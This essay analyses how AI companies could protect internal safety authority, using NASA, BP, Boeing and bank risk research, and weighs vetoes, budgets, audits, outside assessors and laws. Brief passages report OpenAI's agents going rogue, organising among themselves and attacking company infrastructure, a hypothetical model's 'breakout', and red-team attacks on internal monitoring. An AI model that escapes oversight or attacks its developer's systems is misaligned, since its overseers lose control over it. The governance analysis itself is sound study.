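They also found a weakness in the design. The warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but they relied on "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects under review. A reviewer who gets all the evidence from people working to a deadline is less independent than they appear on the organisation chart.

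The three-quarters figure is a result of the simulation, not a forecast for NASA. The researchers chose the equations, and NASA's programme for the independent authority helped pay for the work. Griffin replaced the warrant holders within about a year, so nobody could check the predictions against events. The history behind the model is better established. An earlier report, *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005), pointed out that NASA had reformed itself after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Those protections wore away until the same kind of pressure contributed to the loss of Columbia 17 years later.

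The same laboratory then modelled the development of new spacecraft, with help from 44 NASA employees. In the *ESMD Final Report*, giving safety staff more power greatly improved safety and made cost and schedule only slightly worse. Enforcing deadlines very aggressively changed the completion date by less than 2% but made safety much worse. Putting respected leaders in charge of safety work helped at almost no cost. If this holds outside the model, programme managers who resist a strong safety team tend to overestimate how much money and time it will add to their projects.

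### BP after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. That September BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a central function called Safety & Operational Risk. EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division* reports that the function could intervene in all of BP's technical activities, placed its own experts inside refineries and exploration projects, and audited whether they followed common standards. Its head, Mark Bly, reported to Dudley.

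The local managers lost the most authority. Someone who worked in their unit but answered to Bly could now step in when their practices fell short of BP's standards. The head of exploration and production, Andy Inglis, left the company, and BP split his business into three divisions, according to Process Engineering's *New BP boss moves to tackle disaster-prone performance* (2010). Breaking up the strongest business unit probably made it easier for a central function to challenge its managers. BP also reviewed its incentives, which critics said had encouraged managers to put profit ahead of safety.

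BP had already appointed a safety chief after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (Claims Journal, 2010) reports that, according to a spokesman, Bly would have a stronger role than previous safety chiefs because his representatives in each unit would have authority to intervene. This was in effect an admission that the earlier role had lacked the power it needed.

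The public objections came mostly from people who doubted that BP would use the new power. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog recalled that BP's safety team leader for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had testified, even after the explosion, that cost-cutting did not conflict with safety. "A safe rig is an efficient rig," he said. The group is a persistent critic of the oil industry, but the testimony shows that embedded safety staff may come to think like the managers they work beside, whoever reviews their performance. Bly himself had been BP's head of safety and operations before the new function existed.

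When the function became fully operational in June 2011, Bly told staff that he was "enthused" by the progress so far, PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported. His own opinion is weak evidence of that progress. Better evidence would be how often the function's staff stopped work against a manager's wishes and how often Dudley backed them. Others put less trust in a purely internal solution. When BP pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2012, it also had to accept an outside monitor for its drilling safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) devotes a volume to offshore regulation and what makes a regulator effective.

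### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's engineers used to report to managers in the business units that sell its airliners, military aircraft and services. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, a panel of directors conducted a five-month review of the company and recommended that all engineers report through the chief engineer to the chief executive. FlightGlobal called the change, which affected thousands of people, a major shift for Boeing.

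Boeing also created a Product and Services Safety organisation. Its head, Beth Pasztor, had worked at the company for 34 years and reported to both the chief engineer and a new board committee, according to The Japan Times (2019). Her organisation would investigate concerns that employees raised anonymously. According to IndustryWeek, it would also oversee the Boeing employees who are allowed under US law to certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). These employees had previously reported to the managers of the aircraft programmes they were checking, and some had described heavy pressure from managers.

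Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, began to receive detailed weekly reports of potential safety issues from engineers' meetings for the first time (Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing aims to strengthen engineering oversight after panel review*, 2019). But the business units kept some influence, as Boeing (2019) announced that their heads would help lead its expanded safety review boards. This could make the heads take safety more seriously, or let them regain in board meetings the authority they had formally lost.

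The unit heads put up little open resistance, since they could hardly defend the old arrangement after 346 deaths. A comment article in FlightGlobal argued that the new safety division would need real power to act.

In February 2024 a panel of experts appointed by the FAA reported on how the changes had worked. It found that moving the employees who certify aircraft, so that they reported to different managers, had reduced opportunities for interference. Managers could still retaliate, however, through decisions on salaries and on whom to lay off first. This is unusually direct evidence that a new reporting line can help and still leave the former managers with influence over employees' careers. The panel also found that senior managers and the rest of the workforce had very different views of Boeing's safety culture.

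A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The blowout mainly exposed weaknesses in the factory, while the reporting changes dealt with engineering and certification. Critics still took it as proof that the reforms had failed.

### Do banks with stronger risk officers do better?

Three famous disasters are too few for statistical analysis, and companies that reform after a disaster differ from those that never had one. Banks are easier to study because there are hundreds of them, they publish a lot of data, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis tested all of them at once.

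Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* used information on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies organised their risk management to build an index of how strong and independent their risk staff were. Companies that scored high in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk during it. The version published in 2013 extended the data to cover 1995 to 2010 and found that companies with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk, meaning exposure to rare but very large losses, and a higher return on assets in the next. Companies with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and better stock returns during the crisis.

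*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared US banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board with those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. In a sample of up to 372 banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board had significantly smaller stock losses and a higher return on equity during the crisis. Conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

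Caution could explain both findings. A cautious, well-run bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is cautious, and would have survived the crisis without one. Suppose 50 cautious banks each lose 10% in a crisis, 50 bold banks each lose 30%, and risk officers have no effect. If cautious banks are more likely to have a strong risk officer, the banks that have one will still lose less on average.

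| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong risk officer | 40 | 10 | 14% |
| Weak risk officer or none | 10 | 40 | 26% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would credit strong risk officers with saving their banks 12 percentage points.

Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with much of this problem. They controlled for size, profitability, how the chief executive's pay depended on results, and other characteristics. They also used bank fixed effects, which in practice compare each bank with itself in other years. If a bank is always cautious, its caution can't explain why its risk falls when its risk officer becomes stronger. A bank that has had a terrible year may also hire a risk officer just before its results would have improved anyway, so the 2010 version tested whether past losses could be causing the strong risk controls, and the result held. But these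 methods can't rule out a cause that changes at the same time as the risk controls. For example, a new, more careful chief executive might promote the risk officer and stop risky lending in the same month, and the lending decision alone could explain the fall in risk.

The study by Aebi and colleagues is weaker on this point. It covers only one crisis, so it can't compare how the same bank fared in different crises under different reporting lines. It controls for the board's size and independence and the chief executive's shareholding, but these are not very good measures of caution. It also measures outcomes for shareholders, and a bank can earn a good return on equity by taking risks whose losses would fall on taxpayers.

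Banks that were forced to appoint a risk officer would make a better test than banks that chose to. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required US banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* treats this as a natural experiment, because a bank that appoints an officer under legal pressure isn't necessarily more careful than other banks. The study also warns that such banks may regard the new officer as a nuisance. A mandate may therefore produce officers whom nobody listens to. For AI companies, the bank studies are better evidence that strong risk officers are associated with good results than that an unwilling company would become safer by appointing one.

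### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies face similar organisational problems, since they also have people who want to launch, people who want to check, and a leader who must decide between them. A safety reviewer who depends on the research department for test results is in much the same position as NASA's trusted agents. A safety team that has to examine a new model every few weeks could easily become overloaded in the way Dulac and colleagues simulated. Yet the leading companies have not all drawn the same lesson. Boeing separated its engineers from the business units, while OpenAI moved its safety teams into research.

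Aviation, banking and spaceflight have more outside oversight than AI does. Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX in the United States without FAA approval, and regulators grounded it for 20 months. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's books, and NASA had to answer to Congress. When an internal safety officer at one of these organisations warns that something will not pass outside review, executives know that ignoring her could be expensive. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so a safety officer at an AI company must rely much more on her standing with the chief executive.

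Risk is also harder to measure in AI than in banking. A bank's losses are in dollars, and Ellul and Yerramilli could compare the index they used with those losses. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. Even experienced engineers at NASA struggled when they had to combine several uncertain estimates. Crippen and colleagues described five kinds of model for debris, from how foam breaks off to what the damage does to the shuttle, with errors in each carrying into the next. If the true value at each of the five steps can be 20% higher than the estimate and the errors multiply, the true danger may be 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times the final estimate. The argument that an AI model is safe often depends on a similar chain of estimates: what the model can do, whether a filter stops it, and whether a monitor notices when the filter fails.

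AI companies have less experience of disasters than NASA and little data for calculating risk. But they have an advantage in investigating failures, because an AI incident leaves detailed logs and staff can often rerun the same model under the same conditions to see what went wrong. The shuttle flew only a few times a year, and its worst failures destroyed most of the evidence.

The greatest practical difference between these cases and AI companies is speed. NASA needed 22 months after the inquiry's report to produce a plan that its reviewers would accept, and BP's safety function took nine months to become fully operational. NASA and Boeing had time to make changes because their vehicles were grounded. OpenAI released at least three models in September 2026 alone, so an AI company that took nine months to set up a new authority would have to approve many models under the old one or pause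 releases until the new one was ready.

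## Which arrangements hold up against internal resistance?

None of the main proposals for protecting safety authority has a long record at an AI company. A chief executive can weaken a safety executive's veto by choosing who holds it, and can weaken a protected budget by deciding what counts as safety work. Auditors and outside assessors make problems harder to hide, but they can't stop a model. Legal duties are the hardest to undo, though current laws let companies design most of their own governance.

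| Proposal | Who loses authority | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for a safety executive | Chief executive | Appoint someone who rarely objects |
| Protected budget | Whoever allocates chips | Relabel other work as safety |
| Internal audit | Heads of research and safety | Have the auditors check paperwork instead of models |
| Outside assessors | Managers who control information | Limit what they see and whom they meet |
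| Legal duties | Management as a whole | Comply on paper |

### A veto for a safety executive

A veto means the company can't release a model until a named safety executive agrees. The safety executive would take most of this power from the chief executive, who at OpenAI can currently reject the safety advisers' recommendation. A veto can help even if nobody ever uses it, because product managers who need the safety executive's approval have a good reason to ask for advice months before a release.

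The best objection to a veto is that it changes who gets the job. A chief executive risks little by appointing a stubborn expert as an adviser, because the chief executive can always overrule them. If the post came with a veto, the chief executive might prefer someone easier to work with. Suppose ten dangerous models come up for review over several years. An expert adviser recognises eight of them and persuades the chief executive to hold back five. A compliant official with a veto recognises only four and blocks three. The company would be safer with the adviser, although an expert with a veto could have stopped all eight.

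The objection is much weaker if the board appoints the safety executive, sets their pay and is the only body that can dismiss them. But then the directors need to be able to recognize a good candidate.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest existing example. The company gave the post to its own chief science officer, which shows how much depends on whom the company appoints, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted someone compliant.

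A veto holder may also refuse too often. People will blame her if she approves a product that causes a disaster, but few will notice if she delays a useful one by three months. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed a 2006 shuttle launch and would have stopped it if they had held a veto. The flight was safe, but that doesn't prove them wrong, since a launch can be too risky and still succeed.

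A reasonable compromise is to let the board overrule the safety executive, but only in writing and with reasons. The executive should also have to say what evidence would change her mind, so researchers know what to fix.

### A protected budget

A protected budget guarantees safety work a minimum amount of computing power, staff or money. It takes discretion away from whoever normally allocates computing power, usually the head of research or the chief executive.

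The best-known attempt to reserve computing for safety work is OpenAI's 20% pledge to alignment research, but it was too vague to enforce. A stronger pledge would reserve, say, 5% of the company's current research computing every quarter, on hardware of average quality. The scheduling software would release it automatically, so the safety team would not need an executive's approval to use it.

Automatic delivery has a drawback when the team can't use all the chips it gets. Suppose it receives 5,000 chips and has good experiments for only 3,500. The other 1,500 would sit idle, or the team might invent work for them to protect its claim. It could lend them to the research department, but a department that has planned a launch around borrowed chips will ask for more time when the loan is due. So the software would have to return them on a fixed date, even if that interrupted a training run.

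A fixed share should also prevent some lobbying over amounts, but the teams can still argue about which projects count as safety, so someone outside both departments has to classify them.

Even a well-designed budget only pays for finding problems. It gives the safety team no say over what the company does about them.

### Internal audit that reports to the board

An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk controls work, and it reports to the board instead of management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI companies should adopt this established practice before inventing new ones.

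He based the argument on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. At Larch's developer, the researchers and product managers would be the first line, because they build and sell the model and are responsible for its risks. The safety team would be the second line, and would both help and challenge the researchers. Auditors would be the third line and check the other two, for example by finding out whether the safety team had tested the version of Larch that customers received. A head of safety may therefore dislike audit as much as a head of research does.

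Schuett expected that auditors could find risk controls that don't work, give the directors a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on how well auditors recognise bad practices. He also cited studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. These studies come from other industries and, as with the bank risk officers, well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

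*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) works out the practical choices and rates what each kind of audit would cost.

| What the auditors check | Cost | Friction with releases | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, such as its dangerous abilities and refusals | High | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring | Medium | Medium | At a medium pace |
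| Governance, such as release decisions and board oversight | Low | Low | Slowly |

Auditing a model requires scarce specialists and may be impossible while the model is changing quickly. Auditors who see more technical detail can do better work but are a bigger security risk. Using employees as auditors keeps confidential information inside the company, but an outside firm is more independent, so Gomez and colleagues saw advantages in a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Frequent audits keep the findings current but take up the time of developers and safety staff. By Gomez and colleagues' figures, major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would have to cover three or more.

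Governance audits would appeal to managers partly because they have a low cost and interfere least with a launch. But the low-cost rating assumes that governance does not change often, which was not true in 2026. A January audit of OpenAI or Anthropic would have described arrangements that no longer existed by August.

Management can resist an audit by accepting every finding and fixing none of them. A chief auditor can make this harder by giving the directors a list of overdue fixes at each board meeting, with the name of the executive responsible for each. The board should also approve the audit plan, because otherwise the people being audited can steer auditors toward the parts of the company that work best.

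### Outside assessors who work inside the company

Outside assessors take authority from the managers who decide what a company releases. Until recently, assessors had little of that authority. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR was under a confidentiality agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

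The Hugging Face investigation that summer went further. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described spending six days at OpenAI's offices without payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms, but they wrote that any important removals were noted in the report.

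The terms still shaped the findings, as the investigation concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's planned fixes. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought the attack on OpenAI was probably the more important part, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice. Ajeya Cotra said they learned only on the last day how elaborately the agents had organised themselves. Outsiders might not have found this out if OpenAI had kept to its first invitation.

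On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive promised much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), committing the company to give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the team could also publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

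At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The agreement is voluntary, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

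Negotiating the details was harder than making the promise. In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* said Anthropic then became more flexible, and the company announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

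| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Ongoing | Four months |
| Contact with staff | OpenAI staff answered questions | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must hear about substantive talks with anyone else |
| What the company can withhold | Any non-public information in the report | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |

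Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions within the fixed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other assessors have less freedom to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval first.

OpenAI's terms disappointed many safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet other staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones'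 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes come from the companies' and assessors' own announcements.

The list of approved staff is probably the most damaging restriction. An employee with an awkward fact to report may not be on it, and if she approaches Apollo anyway, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a serious conversation with her. OpenAI has dismissed researchers who had been in contact with outside assessors, so few employees are likely to try.

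Companies take a security risk when they share secrets with outside assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An assessor holding an AI company's most valuable secrets would be a more attractive target. That risk is a good reason to keep the documents on company premises, but a poor reason for the company to choose which employees an assessor may meet.

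Financial ties can also weaken an assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper also warns about assessors who own shares in an AI company or hope to work there later. Anthropic lists financial independence among its conditions for evaluators. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consultancy that it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with.

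METR is in a better position, with about $71 million in funding commitments raised in six months. But it can't investigate a company that refuses it access. A footnote in the Hugging Face report is about METR's need for strong working relationships with companies, so an assessor that companies don't pay may still hesitate to offend them.

Limited access has still produced useful results. METR announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, also with new findings. These results are the strongest evidence for outside assessors, because a company is unlikely to have asked for help with weaknesses it already knew about. However, the assessors' main power is to publish, and neither company announced that the assessors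 could delay a release.

### Duties imposed by law

A legal duty binds the chief executive as well as the safety team, and no one inside the company can repeal it. The two most relevant sets of rules, in Europe and California, deal with internal responsibility differently.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. The Code's eighth safety commitment requires a company to define who oversees its handling of the most serious risks, who manages those risks, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that all of this is adequate and reports the results to the board or a similar body. The company must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

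If the chief executive of Larch's developer named a head of safety but refused her the chips for testing, she could cite the Code as well as an internal promise. But the Code has no minimum percentage, so the two would still argue over what is suitable. Gomez and colleagues pointed out that the Code also lets the company decide how to organise the checks. A chief executive could satisfy much of this on paper with an organisation chart and a small audit team.

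California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing the internal governance practices it uses to make sure it follows its own safety procedures. The framework must also cover how the company reviews risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, how it uses outside assessors, and how it decides when to update the framework. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

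SB 53 doesn't require a safety veto, an audit team or an independent board committee. A company could lawfully publish that its chief executive makes every decision alone. Disclosure still helps, because an employee or journalist can compare the published process with what happened. It helps much less when the framework says only that "appropriate leaders" review the results. A more useful framework would let a reader tell who would have to sign Larch's release and who could refuse.

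Neither set of rules has been in force long enough to show whether it changes decisions. The best evidence is an older case at Meta, where a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission seems to have limited how far the company could automate its risk reviews. The settlement required specific reviews of specific products, and it is much harder to meet that requirement with an organisation chart alone than it is to meet a general duty to govern well.

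### How to introduce a change

Whether a transfer of authority succeeds can depend on how the company carries it out. Consulting the people who will lose authority is useful even when they are certain to object, because they know things that nobody has written down. For example, the head of research at Larch's developer may know that a particular test always fails on Mondays because of a scheduled server update. NASA's experience after Columbia also suggests that staff who had no part in a reform may not feel bound by it.

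But consultation also gives opponents time to organise. The chief executive can limit this by deciding on the transfer first, then asking how to make it work and setting a deadline for responses. Publishing the objections inside the company, with an answer to each, would discourage people from making different arguments to different executives.

Trial periods lower the stakes of a new arrangement. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should treat risk practices much as they treat products, by trying an early version and fixing its problems. He thought critics should pay less attention to gaps in the first version than to how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards, and the approach suits companies that dislike fixed commitments. But it is hard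 to see how anyone could have designed a perfect process for models that didn't exist yet.

A trial can measure delay much better than safety. If one release in ten has a serious hidden problem, the chance that a trial covering six releases includes none is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

A new veto would then seem to have only drawbacks, however good it was. The company could make the trial more informative by planting known flaws in test models and counting how many the safety executive catches. It should also decide beforehand what happens when the trial ends. If the veto lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it, any opponent can end it by waiting out the trial and refusing to agree.

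Deciding before a crisis matters most for emergency powers, because staff in the middle of an incident have no time to discuss who may stop a run. For other reforms, a crisis can help, as it did at BP and Boeing. A head of safety who can't get a reform through in a quiet year should still finish the draft, so that she has a tested plan ready after the next incident.

A company should also make it easy to see when it has taken authority back. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it trained models at its third level of risk, it would define the fourth, including the abilities that would place a model there and tests for early warning signs. It later replaced that commitment, and in May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without having met the original version. Anthropic had disclosed the change to its commitment, but few people would have found it. Obsolete's *Anthropic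 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the main version history didn't highlight the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did discuss it. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to its published revisions.

SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies could also list the commitments they have dropped, with the date of each removal and the name of the person who approved it. An executive could still remove a safety veto, but would have to defend the decision under their own name.

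### A redesigned release decision

Suppose that Larch's developer rebuilds its release process after the model's breakout in week five. At present the safety team gets five working days for its final tests, a committee takes two more, and the chief executive approves the release a day later. The board only receives a briefing. In the new process:

1. The research team hands over a frozen copy of the model. If it changes the model afterwards, the affected tests start again.
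2. The safety team has ten working days and a reserved supply of chips. Outside assessors get the same copy on the first day and send their findings to the board's safety committee as well as to management.
3. The head of safety has two days to approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse it in writing. The board's committee appoints her, sets her pay and is the only body that can dismiss her.
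4. The chief executive has two days to appeal against a refusal, and the committee has five to decide. If it misses the deadline, the refusal stands.
5. If the committee overrules her, it gives written reasons to the assessors and to staff who have already seen the evidence.

The head of research and the product managers help set the review deadlines, which protect them from an endless review. The process runs for a year and then continues unless the board votes publicly to end it.

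| Working days | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests | 5 | 10 |
| Review and decision | 3 | 2 |
| Total without an appeal | 8 | 12 |
| Appeal to the board's committee | None | 7 |

If the chief executive appeals on one release in five, the average release takes

12 + 0.2 × 7 = 13.4 days

The new process adds 5.4 days per release, or about 22 working days a year for a company with four major releases. This excludes the time needed to repair a model that the committee agrees is unsafe. If each day of delay costs $5 million, the new process costs about $27 million per release. Counting only money, this is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 2.7 percentage points, or of a $10 billion disaster by at least 0.27 percentage points.

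The main weak point is the decision about which releases need the process. The developer also ships about 40 small updates a year, and nobody could spend 12 days on each, so the head of research labels them minor and releases them directly. An update that gives Larch a much better set of hacking tools might get the same label. If the head of safety did the labelling instead, she could gradually bring every update under her control.

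Each year, internal auditors could examine ten of the 40 updates, chosen at random. If the head of research had mislabelled four of the 40, the auditors would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one, which should discourage him from mislabelling updates regularly. If he had mislabelled only one, the chance would be 25%, and customers might have been using that update for months before the auditors found it.
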